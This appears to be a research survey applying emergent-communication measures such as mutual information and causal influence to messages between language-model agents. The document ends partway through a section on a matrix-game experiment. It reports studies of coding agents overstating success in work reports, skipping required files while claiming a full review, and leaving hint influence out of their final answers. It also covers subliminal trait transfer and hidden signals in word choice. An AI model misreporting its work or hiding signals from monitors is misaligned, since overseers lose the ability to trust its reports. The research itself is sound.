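# Applying emergent-communication interpretability methods to populations of language-model agents

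## How trained agents and language-model agents send messages

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop through training because it earns them reward, with no meaning fixed in advance. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau et al., 2024) reviews 181 publications on the subject and dates the surge in research to 2016 to 2018, when researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which trains agents mainly by rewarding success. People usually couldn't understand the agents' signals, so researchers built tests and measures to find out what the signals carried and whether any agent used them. Agents built from language models now exchange messages too, mostly in ordinary human language. Whether the older tools are useful for studying these messages depends on how the two kinds of system work.

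### Signals learned from reward

The standard experiment in emergent communication is the referential game. A sender sees a target object and sends a message to a receiver, who reads it and must pick the target from several candidates. The design goes back to a sender-receiver game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meaning by convention.

In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed the smallest version, which has two equally likely targets, 1 and 2, and two symbols, A and B. The sender has an urn for each target, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each symbol, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current target and sends the symbol on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn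 for that symbol and picks the target marked on it. Both players put their balls back. If the pick was right, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from. If it was wrong, they add nothing.

At the start the symbols carry no information and the pair succeeds half the time. Suppose the first success comes with target 1 and symbol A. The sender's urn for target 1 now holds two A balls and one B, so the sender will use A for that target with probability 2/3, and the receiver will answer A by picking 1 with the same probability. The pair's overall chance of success rises only from 50% to a little over 51%, but each further success makes the pair more likely to repeat the choices that worked. Argiento and colleagues proved that the success rate tends to 100% with probability 1. A ends up standing for target 1 and B for target 2 in half of all runs, and the reverse happens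 in the other half.

Nothing about the objects favours either code. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that swapping the symbols in both players' strategies leaves every payoff unchanged, and this symmetry makes the meanings purely conventional. An outsider who sees an A cannot tell what it stands for without watching the pair play, and a receiver from another pair may well give it the opposite meaning. Neural networks have the same problem. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which independently trained agents could not understand each other's codes.

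The codes also become hard to decipher when the inputs are richer. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes a referential game played with photographs. The sender network sees two pictures drawn from about 500 categories, such as a dog and a car, and sends one symbol to identify the target. The receiver network sees the same two pictures in random order and selects one. The networks learned to play well, but their symbols probably carried comparisons of shallow visual properties rather than words for categories such as dogs and cars. When Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the experiment and then gave the trained agents random noise in place of photographs, the agents communicated nearly as well. Lazaridou and Baroni note that a strategy such as comparing average brightness in patches of the two images might need as few as two symbols.

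Longer messages are harder to interpret. Sometimes their symbols run from general to specific. In one game, the "word" for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where the first number went with food, the second with baked food and the third with pizza. More often, an analyst does not know where one word ends and the next begins, what a symbol refers to, or whether the agents use it the same way in different contexts. In tasks where agents can earn reward without talking, it is also unclear whether they communicate at all, that is, whether messages depend on what the sender knows or will do (positive signaling) and whether the receiver acts differently because of them (positive listening).

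### Measuring the information in a signal

Many of the tools use two quantities from information theory. Mutual information measures, in bits, how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the sender in the two-symbol game uses the right symbol nine times in ten. Before the message arrives, the receiver faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the target. Afterwards the odds are nine to one, which leaves about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between target and message is the difference, 0.53 bits. This is written I(T; M) = H(T) − H(T | M), where H stands for uncertainty, T for the target and M for the message. A perfect code would score 1 bit, and a sender who picked symbols at random would score 0.

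Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a distribution P and a reference distribution Q over the same options, it is the sum of P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)] over all options x. In the same example, the symbol A moves the probabilities of the two targets from 50/50 to 90/10, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is again 0.53 bits. The two figures match because mutual information is this divergence averaged over all the messages the sender might send. Skyrms uses the same idea when he measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence depends on direction, so taking 50/50 as P and 90/10 as Q gives 0.74 bits. The formula can also compare a receiver's choices under two different messages, or a model's word probabilities before and after training.

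High information does not guarantee success. Skyrms describes a pair who use their symbols with perfect regularity while the receiver always does the wrong thing. Their signals carry the maximum information about both the target and the receiver's act, but the pair receives no payoff.

### Agents built from language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of human text to predict what comes next. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define a language-model agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that assembles the model's prompt, calls external tools and keeps track of the state of the task. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness must include anything needed from earlier steps in the new prompt.

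A multi-agent system needs a channel between the agents and a controller, explicit or implicit, that determines which agent writes next. *Beyond tokens* (2026) adds to this definition a system prompt for each agent, containing standing instructions that fix its role. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), for instance, prompts a code-repair agent to fix a submitted code change, explain the fix, and stop reasoning and calling tools once it has enough information. Agents in a team may differ in almost nothing but their roles. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a class of systems whose agents are copies of one model with different prompts.

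A message usually travels as text. The sender generates a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the harness pastes it into the receiver's context, which is all the text the receiving model reads before it writes. The context can also hold other information. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents with a limited view of a grid must cooperate, has one prompt template that places recent communications beside a summary of visible resources and a list of remembered warehouse tiles. Designers also decide how much of an earlier exchange to pass on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the full history, a summary by another agent, and a selection of the most relevant messages as options. A summary saves space but can lose details, so anyone studying such a system needs to know what text reached the receiver, which may differ from what the sender wrote.

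Agents can also communicate without addressing each other directly. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes MetaGPT, a framework modelled on a software company, in which agents publish messages to a shared pool and subscribe to those that concern their role. Other teams of agents share files or a common memory. Qi and colleagues count it as implicit communication when agents infer each other's intentions from actions and changes in the environment. Some systems pass latent messages, made of a model's internal numbers, instead of text.

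The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can stay frozen while the agents work. Anything an agent learns from its partners is then kept in its context or in stored memory. Some designers instead train the model further. FAMA fine-tunes its language model during the task to fit the model's knowledge of language to the task's requirements, and MAPoRL uses reinforcement learning to bring out specialised roles. Reward then shapes the messages again, which makes language drift, the movement of messages away from human usage, possible.

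### A reviewer writing to a fixer

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a code-review pipeline with three agents. An implementer tries to fix a bug, a reviewer reads the patch and comments on it, and a fixer revises the code in response. Each agent works in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and they share no conversation. The fixer gets the patched code, the comments, and an instruction whose basic form is "Fix the issues identified in the review comments." The reviewer is therefore the sender, the fixer is the receiver, and the comments are the message.

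In one run the implementer, a Claude Opus model, correctly fixed how the qutebrowser browser handles colour values, and its patch passed all tests. The reviewer commented: "No regression tests added. Add tests covering percentages and boundary values." The fixer, a weaker Claude Sonnet model, added the tests. It also rewrote the rounding arithmetic, which the comment had not mentioned, and broke an existing test. A reader could not have predicted this failure from the comment alone. In its log, the fixer dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

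Such regressions were rare. Of 15 tasks that the implementer had already solved completely, the reviewer flagged something in eight, and one got worse after the fixer's changes. But the weaker fixer, Sonnet, changed much more code when the comments were detailed. Over 64 trials on 16 tasks, covering both models, Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines after reading full comments with their reasoning and 19 after reading short summaries, while Opus changed 11 and 9. Softening the instruction to let the fixer skip an issue when unsure removed Sonnet's worst regressions and hardly affected Opus. The effect of a comment therefore depends on the model that reads it and on the surrounding text.

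*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same hand-over to evaluate automated reviews. Each review goes to a separate coding agent, which revises the code, and the revised code is run against tests derived from human reviewers' concerns. In one case, the human reviewer had asked for a text field with no length limit. The automated review identified the same problem but suggested a longer limit, and the revised code failed the test. A language model acting as judge had counted the two reviews as raising the same concern. Similar pipelines are also in commercial use. Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* describes a coding agent, Devin, that picks up comments from automated reviewers and fixes the code with no human in between.

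### Differences that matter for the tools

The most obvious difference is the number of possible messages. In the two-symbol game, an analyst who replaces A with B has tried every alternative. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of only twenty tokens, so the result of replacing one text with another depends heavily on which replacement the researcher chooses. Mutual information is harder to measure for the same reason. For two symbols, a small table of how often each occurs with each target is enough. Two review comments hardly ever have identical wording, so somebody must first decide which texts count as the same message. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether they do. Zhang and colleagues found that a human reviewer and the coding agent Codex had raised the same objection to one line of code, but their comments scored zero on BLEU-4, a common measure of word overlap.

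The messages also differ in where their meaning comes from. Symbols in a referential game start with no meaning and acquire it through reward, whereas a language model uses words as it learned them from human text. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* lists as a practical benefit that a human supervisor can read the agents' exchange without decoding it, and Chen and colleagues call such messages "inherently interpretable". That may be an overstatement, but the analyst does start from a better position. The ordinary reading of a review comment gives the analyst a hypothesis to test about what the comment conveys, but for a string like 5261 2250 5211 the analyst has to find a hypothesis first.

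Emergent codes change as training adjusts the agents' weights, so researchers can save copies of the agents during training and compare them under fixed conditions. Language-model agents with frozen weights can still come to use a term differently during a conversation, but the new usage is lost with the context unless a memory file preserves it. Researchers measuring such agents have to hold the preceding transcript fixed, because the same message might have a different effect in the second round than in the twentieth. If designers also train the model further, both kinds of change can occur together, and separating them takes care.

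Finally, the referential game has one declared channel, and if it is blocked, the receiver can only guess. Among language-model agents, the same information may also reach the receiver through a shared file, a summary or the work product itself. Imbue's separate sandboxes close most of these routes, but the fixer still reads the implementer's patch and may notice there what the reviewer pointed out. If a researcher deletes the reviewer's comment and the fixer makes the same fix, this shows that the fixer could manage without the comment on that task, but not whether it uses comments at all.

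## Why a readable message may not be a transparent one

Researchers who study groups of language-model agents often treat the transcript as a direct view of what the agents are doing, with good reason. In older simulations of artificial societies, agents followed hand-coded rules and exchanged abstract information. Van Duijn and colleagues argue that language-model agents are easier to study because their interactions are "readable and interpretable by researchers", who can follow the intermediate steps and compare the exchange with human conversation.

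Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) make the fullest version of this argument in *Conversable Complexity*, a paper written for artificial life, the field that builds artificial systems to study lifelike behaviour. A small table of rules is enough to predict a cell in a simple grid simulation, but no such table exists for a language model. Najarro and colleagues hold that a group of language models can still be both complex and open to inspection, because the agents think, interact and leave records in natural language. A researcher can read the messages, edit an agent's memory file and rerun the simulation, or ask an agent why it declined to act. They expect even changes in what a word means to show up in the dialogue.

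Readability has practical value too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) lists being readable by bystanders as one benefit of a shared language, and notes that bystanders lose this benefit when agents switch to latent messages. *Beyond tokens* favours latent messages for the amount of information they carry, but calls immediate readability natural language's "one decisive advantage". It describes a division of labour in which designers keep ordinary text for whatever humans need to oversee.

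Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, accept that natural language helps human overseers but argue that it serves the agents badly. A working model represents its task as a long list of numbers, its internal state. Writing turns that state into a sentence, and many different states can produce the same sentence. A reviewer that ran a project's whole test suite and a reviewer that ran one short script might both write "tests pass". The receiver therefore cannot recover the sender's state from the message, and Zhou and colleagues expect the errors to add up over many exchanges. Every useful summary drops detail, so the loss is a weak objection by itself. It matters when the receiver, or a human reading the messages, needs the missing detail.

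### Four premises

Call a message transparent if its ordinary reading tells a human both what the sender conveyed and what the receiver took from it. To get from "I can read this" to "this is transparent", a reader has to assume four things:

1. The words keep their ordinary meaning.
2. They report what actually moved the sender.
3. The receiver acts on that meaning.
4. The text carries nothing else that matters.

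Suppose a reviewing agent sends the message "tests pass, safe to merge" to a merging agent, which can add a patch to the project's main code. Each assumption a reader makes about this message can be wrong, even though the message is easy to read.

The words in a readable message may have lost their ordinary meaning. If a reviewer agent ends every review by saying the code is "safe to merge", the phrase may come to mean only "review finished". This shift can happen through further training or over a long interaction, and the wording stays the same when the meaning changes.

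The reviewer may have approved the patch for another reason, perhaps because the implementer's covering note sounded confident. The tests did pass, but the reviewer would have approved the patch without running them.

The merging agent may not act on the meaning of the reviewer's message. It might merge after any message, including "tests fail", or it might have already decided after reading the patch.

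The text may also carry information besides its meaning. If developers later train the merging agent on thousands of the reviewer's messages, that agent may pick up a trait of the reviewer that no message mentions. A sender could also hide a signal in its choice of words, where a human reader would have no reason to look.

### Content, information and effect

Readable messages can be hard to interpret partly because the "meaning" of a message can refer to three things: its literal content, as a competent reader of English would understand it; the information it encodes about the sender's situation, as in positive signaling; and its effect on the reader's behaviour, as in positive listening. These usually occur together, but each can occur alone.

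A message can have literal content, encode information, or affect another agent's behaviour without doing either of the others. For example, a reviewer might write "tests pass, safe to merge" under every patch, good or bad, while the merging agent ignores the message and consults the test server. The message has literal content, but it encodes nothing about the patch and has no effect. If the reviewer leaves a blank line at the end of a message only when it has run the tests itself, the blank line encodes that fact, even though it has no literal content and no agent's behaviour depends on it. A fault in the harness might also replace every review with the same garbled string, while the merging agent merges whenever a review arrives. The string has no literal content and encodes nothing about the patch, but the agent would not have merged the patch without it.

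A true sentence can carry very little information about what the reader wants to know. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages. The agents write and run their own tests, and hidden tests then decide whether each stage succeeded. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests. *FeatureArc* also examined 161 combinations of task and stage in which some final self-tests had passed and others had failed. The hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time after a passing self-test and 47.9% of the time after a failing one. At those rates, if passing and failing self-tests were equally common, a self-test result would carry about 0.002 bits of information about the hidden-test result. By comparison, the noisy sender in the two-symbol game, who used the right symbol nine times in ten, conveyed 0.53 bits.

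A reader who knew whether the previous stage had succeeded would interpret the message "tests pass" more accurately. Passing self-tests were misleading 28.7% of the time after a stage that had succeeded and 75.5% of the time after one that had failed. The message would be literally true in all these cases, but how much a reader should infer from it about safety depends on facts it leaves out.

### False reports

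Coding agents write many messages like the reviewer's, and researchers can compare them with the agents' logs. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They checked the claims in each report against the record of what the agent had done and seen. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support.

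Yang and colleagues also collected claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch that the user's pull request did not track, so the requested change never reached the pull request. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version of the code. Of the claims that the researchers could classify, 69% overstated success in this way.

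These two agents had real evidence, and it probably did influence them. A reader of the first report would have understood why the agent thought it had finished, but would have been misled about whether it had. So a false report can be consistent with the assumption that the words report what influenced the sender, because the message may faithfully reproduce a bad inference.

"Tests pass" also leaves open which tests the agent ran. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examines failed coding attempts in which the agent's last test run had passed and its closing message claimed success. In 93 of 184 attempts, the agent's last run used the project's own test suite. In the rest, the agent ran its own script or a narrower selection of tests. A human reader would probably want to know which tests were run, although all 184 attempts failed regardless.

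Sometimes the agent's words do misrepresent the basis of its verdict. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to review a set of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent never opened at least one of the required files. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these incomplete runs were misleading. The agent either claimed a complete review, which its own context contradicted, or failed to mention the gap. A reader of such a report would think the verdict was based on all the files when it was based on only some of them. In the runs with misleading reports, the agent was also more likely to miss defects that the researchers had planted.

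### Stated reasons and actual causes

An agent's report can describe its work accurately and still leave out why the agent reached its verdict. Logs are less help with this because they record what the agent did, not which part of its input led to the verdict. Researchers get around this by adding a known influence to the input themselves.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion that the user favours a particular answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Young checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale,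 and training method and model family predicted it better than size did. Yanda Chen and colleagues had used the same six kinds of hint in 2025 and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because Young applied three different classifiers to the same cases and got rates that differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. Young's most relevant result for agents comes from a cruder method, a keyword search, which found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, a receiver that gets only the answer doesn't see what was left out. In Imbue's pipeline, for instance, the fixer gets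 the reviewer's finished comments, so a reason that appears only in the reviewer's thinking text never reaches it.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single acknowledgment rate for a model would not show this difference.

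Planted hints might themselves cause the unfaithful reasoning they are used to measure. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them and looks for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and support each with a different line of reasoning. Models trained to think at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

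In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) went further and searched for the causes of naturally occurring errors. In one case, which closely resembles code review, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b and left the arithmetic alone, it made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The original names had misled the model, but a review comment containing this error would read as a plain statement about arithmetic, and nothing in it would point to the names.

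Najarro and colleagues would let a researcher ask the agent why it made the mistake. That helps only if the agent knows something about its own behaviour that an outsider does not. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would alter its own behaviour and the other's, using the same kind of data for both. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves, so the experiment gave no sign of inside knowledge. Other researchers do report a limited ability of this kind, and the result may not hold for larger models. It is still a reason to treat an agent's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the supposed cause and running the agent again.

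### Traits that pass through training text

Evidence against the last assumption, that the text carries nothing else that matters, comes from subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait of another from text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, gave a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loved owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this setup in which a typical prompt lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values. The owl-loving teacher continues with 654, 823, 571 and so on.

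Cloud and colleagues discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this filter removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, and that Cloud and colleagues kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, to produce the teacher's answers. The student never saw the prompt about owls, but afterwards it named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Harmful tendencies passed through numbers in the same way.

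Agents seldom send each other lists of random numbers, so an experiment with ordinary sentences is more relevant. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to paraphrase sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for preserving the meaning, and removed any that contained words associated with the animal. They then trained one student on 10,000 of these paraphrases and a control student on paraphrases from a teacher with no such prompt. When the animal was a dolphin, the first student chose it 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

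Gisler and colleagues then had the teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrase insults about them, such as one calling them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, although a human reading this training text would have expected it to fall.

Text can carry a strong hidden signal even when each item looks ordinary. The system prompt slightly changes the teacher's odds of choosing each word or number. Suppose each answer is 1% more likely with the owl prompt than without it. One answer then gives log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits, of evidence that the prompt was present, which is too little for any reader to notice. Ten thousand answers give about 144 bits, which is overwhelming evidence. Training accumulates these small tendencies because each example adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more likely. If the student started from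 the same weights as the teacher, one way to make all these answers more likely is to move towards the state the owl prompt produced. Researchers still disagree about the details. Some attribute the transfer to links inside the model between an animal's name and unrelated tokens, and others to the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens.

The effect also depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. When they adjusted all of a student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small correction added to the model's frozen weights, the figure was 87%. For a 4,000-by-4,000 weight matrix, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter builds the whole correction from one column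 and one row, or 8,000 numbers.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had earlier concluded that the effect was a by-product of adapters (LoRA is the usual method of training them). In their experiments it peaked at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the peak disappeared and the smallest adapters transferred the preference most strongly. Penalties that kept larger adapters close to the original model also increased transfer, as did a greater number of distinct examples. Adapters therefore seem to be one of several ways to limit how far a model can move in training, and these limits favour transfer.

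Nief and colleagues' finding about context has held up better. A student they trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when tested with that prompt, and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. Vo and colleagues passed an owl preference down a chain of ten students, each trained on its predecessor's numbers. The share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 55.6% in the first student to 21.1% in the tenth. Without the default prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, although measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teachers' direction. Developers might therefore miss a trait that a model picked up under one role's system prompt if they test the model in another role.

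This does not mean that an agent acquires a trait by reading a message. A message such as "tests pass, safe to merge" changes a frozen model's context but not its weights. Subliminal learning requires updating the student's weights to imitate thousands of examples, and it is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. The numbers contain no message about owls for the student to decode.

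These experiments are therefore weak evidence that the messages themselves are dangerous in a team of agents with frozen weights. They matter when developers train models on the transcripts, particularly if the agents are copies of one model. Even if a human reads every message and finds nothing wrong, the transcripts may still be unsafe to train on.

Inspection can help even in such cases. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answered ordinary instructions and the researchers tried to filter out any sign of its preference. The preference sometimes passed to students built on other base models. Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered answers, and that human readers and language models could often spot them. An apparent hidden channel may therefore be ordinary meaning that the first filter missed.

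### Why readability still counts

The failures above are common enough to matter, but readable text is still more transparent than invented symbols. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim in 63% of the reports they sampled, and some of the false claims they describe were minor, such as an agent reporting that the number of pending tasks had risen to 14 when it was 10. These results are somewhat less reassuring when agents rely on each other's reports. At that rate, if five agents each relied on the previous one's report and errors were independent, only about one chain in ten would be free of unfaithful claims.

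Stated reasons often do matter to the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests this by altering a model's internal numbers at a written reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes as the alteration predicts. In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of the steps passed. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% passed, with the rate falling from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step problems. The more common test, which edits the written text and looks at the answer, gave 88.2% for Qwen3-4B, making its reasoning look somewhat more faithful than it was. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that the causal role of written reasoning varies with task difficulty. A chain of thought that leaves out part of the computation can still be useful to a monitor if it tends to mention what the monitor is looking for.

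Some readable messages deserve more trust than others, and a reader can tell which from their content. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares these coding agents' final reports with their records. All nine of the unsupported reports claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. These numbers are small, but they suggest "two tests still fail" is safer to take at face value than "tests pass, safe to merge".

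The strongest argument for natural language is that a false sentence makes a claim that someone can check. Yang and colleagues built a detector that picks out the claims in an agent's work report and compares each with the agent's record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. A language model given the same record and simply asked to find unfaithful claims caught 60%. An invented code contains no such claims to check. But the detector needed the agent's record as well as its report. Someone who has only the messages can see that the reviewer wrote "tests pass" but cannot tell which tests it ran, or whether it ran any.

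## Sending information without anyone using it

A truthful "tests pass" message has no effect if the agent merging the code ignores it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, found this problem in agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents' messages revealed what they were about to do, but their partners nearly always acted the same way whichever message they received. By most measures researchers used at the time, these agents appeared to be communicating.

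### Signaling and listening

Lowe and colleagues split communication into two conditions. One is positive signaling, which an agent shows if the messages it sends over an episode depend statistically on its observations or actions. The definition does not require a receiver, so an agent could satisfy it alone.

An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent changes its behaviour. Write π(o, m) for the receiver's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions after observing o and receiving m. The receiver is listening if there is at least one message m for which

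‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

where 0 is an empty message and the bars stand for the distance between the sequences of events that would follow in the two cases.

Lowe and colleagues admit that most agents with a channel will meet both conditions to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how much they signal and listen. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) adds sensitivity, the number of alternative messages that would have changed the receiver's action. A receiver that reacts only to whether a message has arrived, not to its content, has a sensitivity of 1, because only silence would change its action.

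A receiver can listen to a message and still act on it wrongly. In the pair Skyrms describes, the receiver listens perfectly but always does the wrong thing. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) applies a stricter standard to language-model agents by distinguishing whether agents find and send the relevant evidence from whether recipients use it correctly.

### Three measures

Speaker consistency (SC) is the mutual information between an agent's message m and the same agent's next action a:

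SC = Σ p(m, a) log [p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a))]

The sum runs over all pairs of message and action, and researchers estimate p(m, a) by counting how often each pair occurs over many games. A high score means that the message predicts the sender's next action. An agent that always sends the same symbol and takes the same action scores 0. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. Because the measure involves only the sender, it can detect signaling but not listening.

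Instantaneous coordination (IC), also from Jaques and colleagues, uses the same formula but takes *a* to be the receiver's next action. Lowe and colleagues class it as a measure of listening, but point out that it pools the counts from all games, which can hide a strong effect.

Their own measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), works on one situation at a time. The researcher holds the situation s fixed, gives the receiver each possible message in turn, and records the probabilities of its actions. For that situation,

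CIC(s) = Σ p(m | s) p(a | m, s) log [p(a | m, s) / p(a | s)]

Here p(m | s) is the probability that the sender sends m in situation s, p(a | m, s) is the probability that the receiver then does a, and p(a | s) is the receiver's probability of doing a in s, averaged over the messages. The overall CIC is the average over situations. It is the average KL divergence between the receiver's action distribution after a particular message and its action distribution in that situation averaged over all messages.

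Suppose a sender announces "left" or "right" equally often, and the receiver chooses between action A, going left, and action B, going right. In half of all situations the two agents need to meet, and in the other half they need to avoid each other. The receiver's probability of choosing A is:

| Message | Agents need to meet | Agents need to avoid each other | Both situations pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
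| "left" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "right" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When the agents need to meet, the receiver chooses A half the time on average. After "left", the probabilities move from 50/50 to 90/10, a divergence of 0.53 bits, as in the two-symbol game. The other three cases give the same result by symmetry, so the CIC is 0.53 bits. IC is zero because it uses only the pooled column, where the receiver goes left half the time after either message. The receiver's choice depends heavily on the message, but IC does not detect this because the right response to "left" depends on the situation.

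IC can also be high when the receiver ignores the message. Suppose both agents see a sign showing which of the two roads is closed, and each road is closed equally often. The sender announces the open road, but the receiver ignores the message and follows the sign. The message predicts the receiver's action perfectly, so IC is 1 bit, but CIC is 0 because the receiver would take the same road after any message. Lowe and colleagues list a positive IC as sufficient evidence of listening, which seems too lenient whenever the two agents share information.

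The same problem affects some later work. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measured "positive listening" by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. In one of their tasks, where predators hunt prey on a grid, two predators that saw the same prey might send similar messages and make similar moves without reading each other's messages. (These predators probably did listen, since they got much more reward with a channel than without one.) In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "positive listening" means the gain in reward when communication is on, and "speaker consistency" means the similarity between messages about the same kind of event. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore needs to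 check how each measure was computed.

### The matrix-game experiment

Lowe and colleagues tested the measures on matrix games, in which two agents each choose an action and a table gives the reward for every combination. They used tables with 2, 4 and 8 actions per agent, and gave the agents 4, 6 and 10 symbols respectively. In each round, one agent, chosen at random, sent a symbol, the other saw it and sent one back, and then both acted at the same time. Each agent could see both agents' payoffs and both messages, but remembered nothing from earlier rounds. The agents' interests overlapped only in part, so a game might reward some coordination.

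When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. They each settled on one action or, in games where one agent's gain was the other's loss, cycled through their actions. Speaker consistency in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 0.000. An agent that always faces the same payoffs can adapt directly to its partner's habits, so it has little use for messages.

Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made a partner's next move harder to predict, and the agents showed signs of communicating. In the two-action games, speaker consistency rose to 0.202 nats, compared with about 0.001 for agents that sent random symbols. The highest possible score with two actions is 0.693 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) A plot of one agent's messages against its actions showed it clearly signaling its next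 move. This could mean that the agents had learned to warn each other of their next moves.

To test this explanation, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents whose messages never arrived. Each agent chose a symbol as before, but its partner saw a random symbol instead, so nothing an agent sent could affect its partner or its own reward. Speaker consistency, computed from the symbols the agents had originally chosen, hardly changed:

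| Training condition | 2×2 payoffs | 4×4 payoffs | 8×8 payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages also barely changed the agents' reward. In the two-action games, they earned an average of 1.43 with a working channel and 1.42 with a scrambled one.

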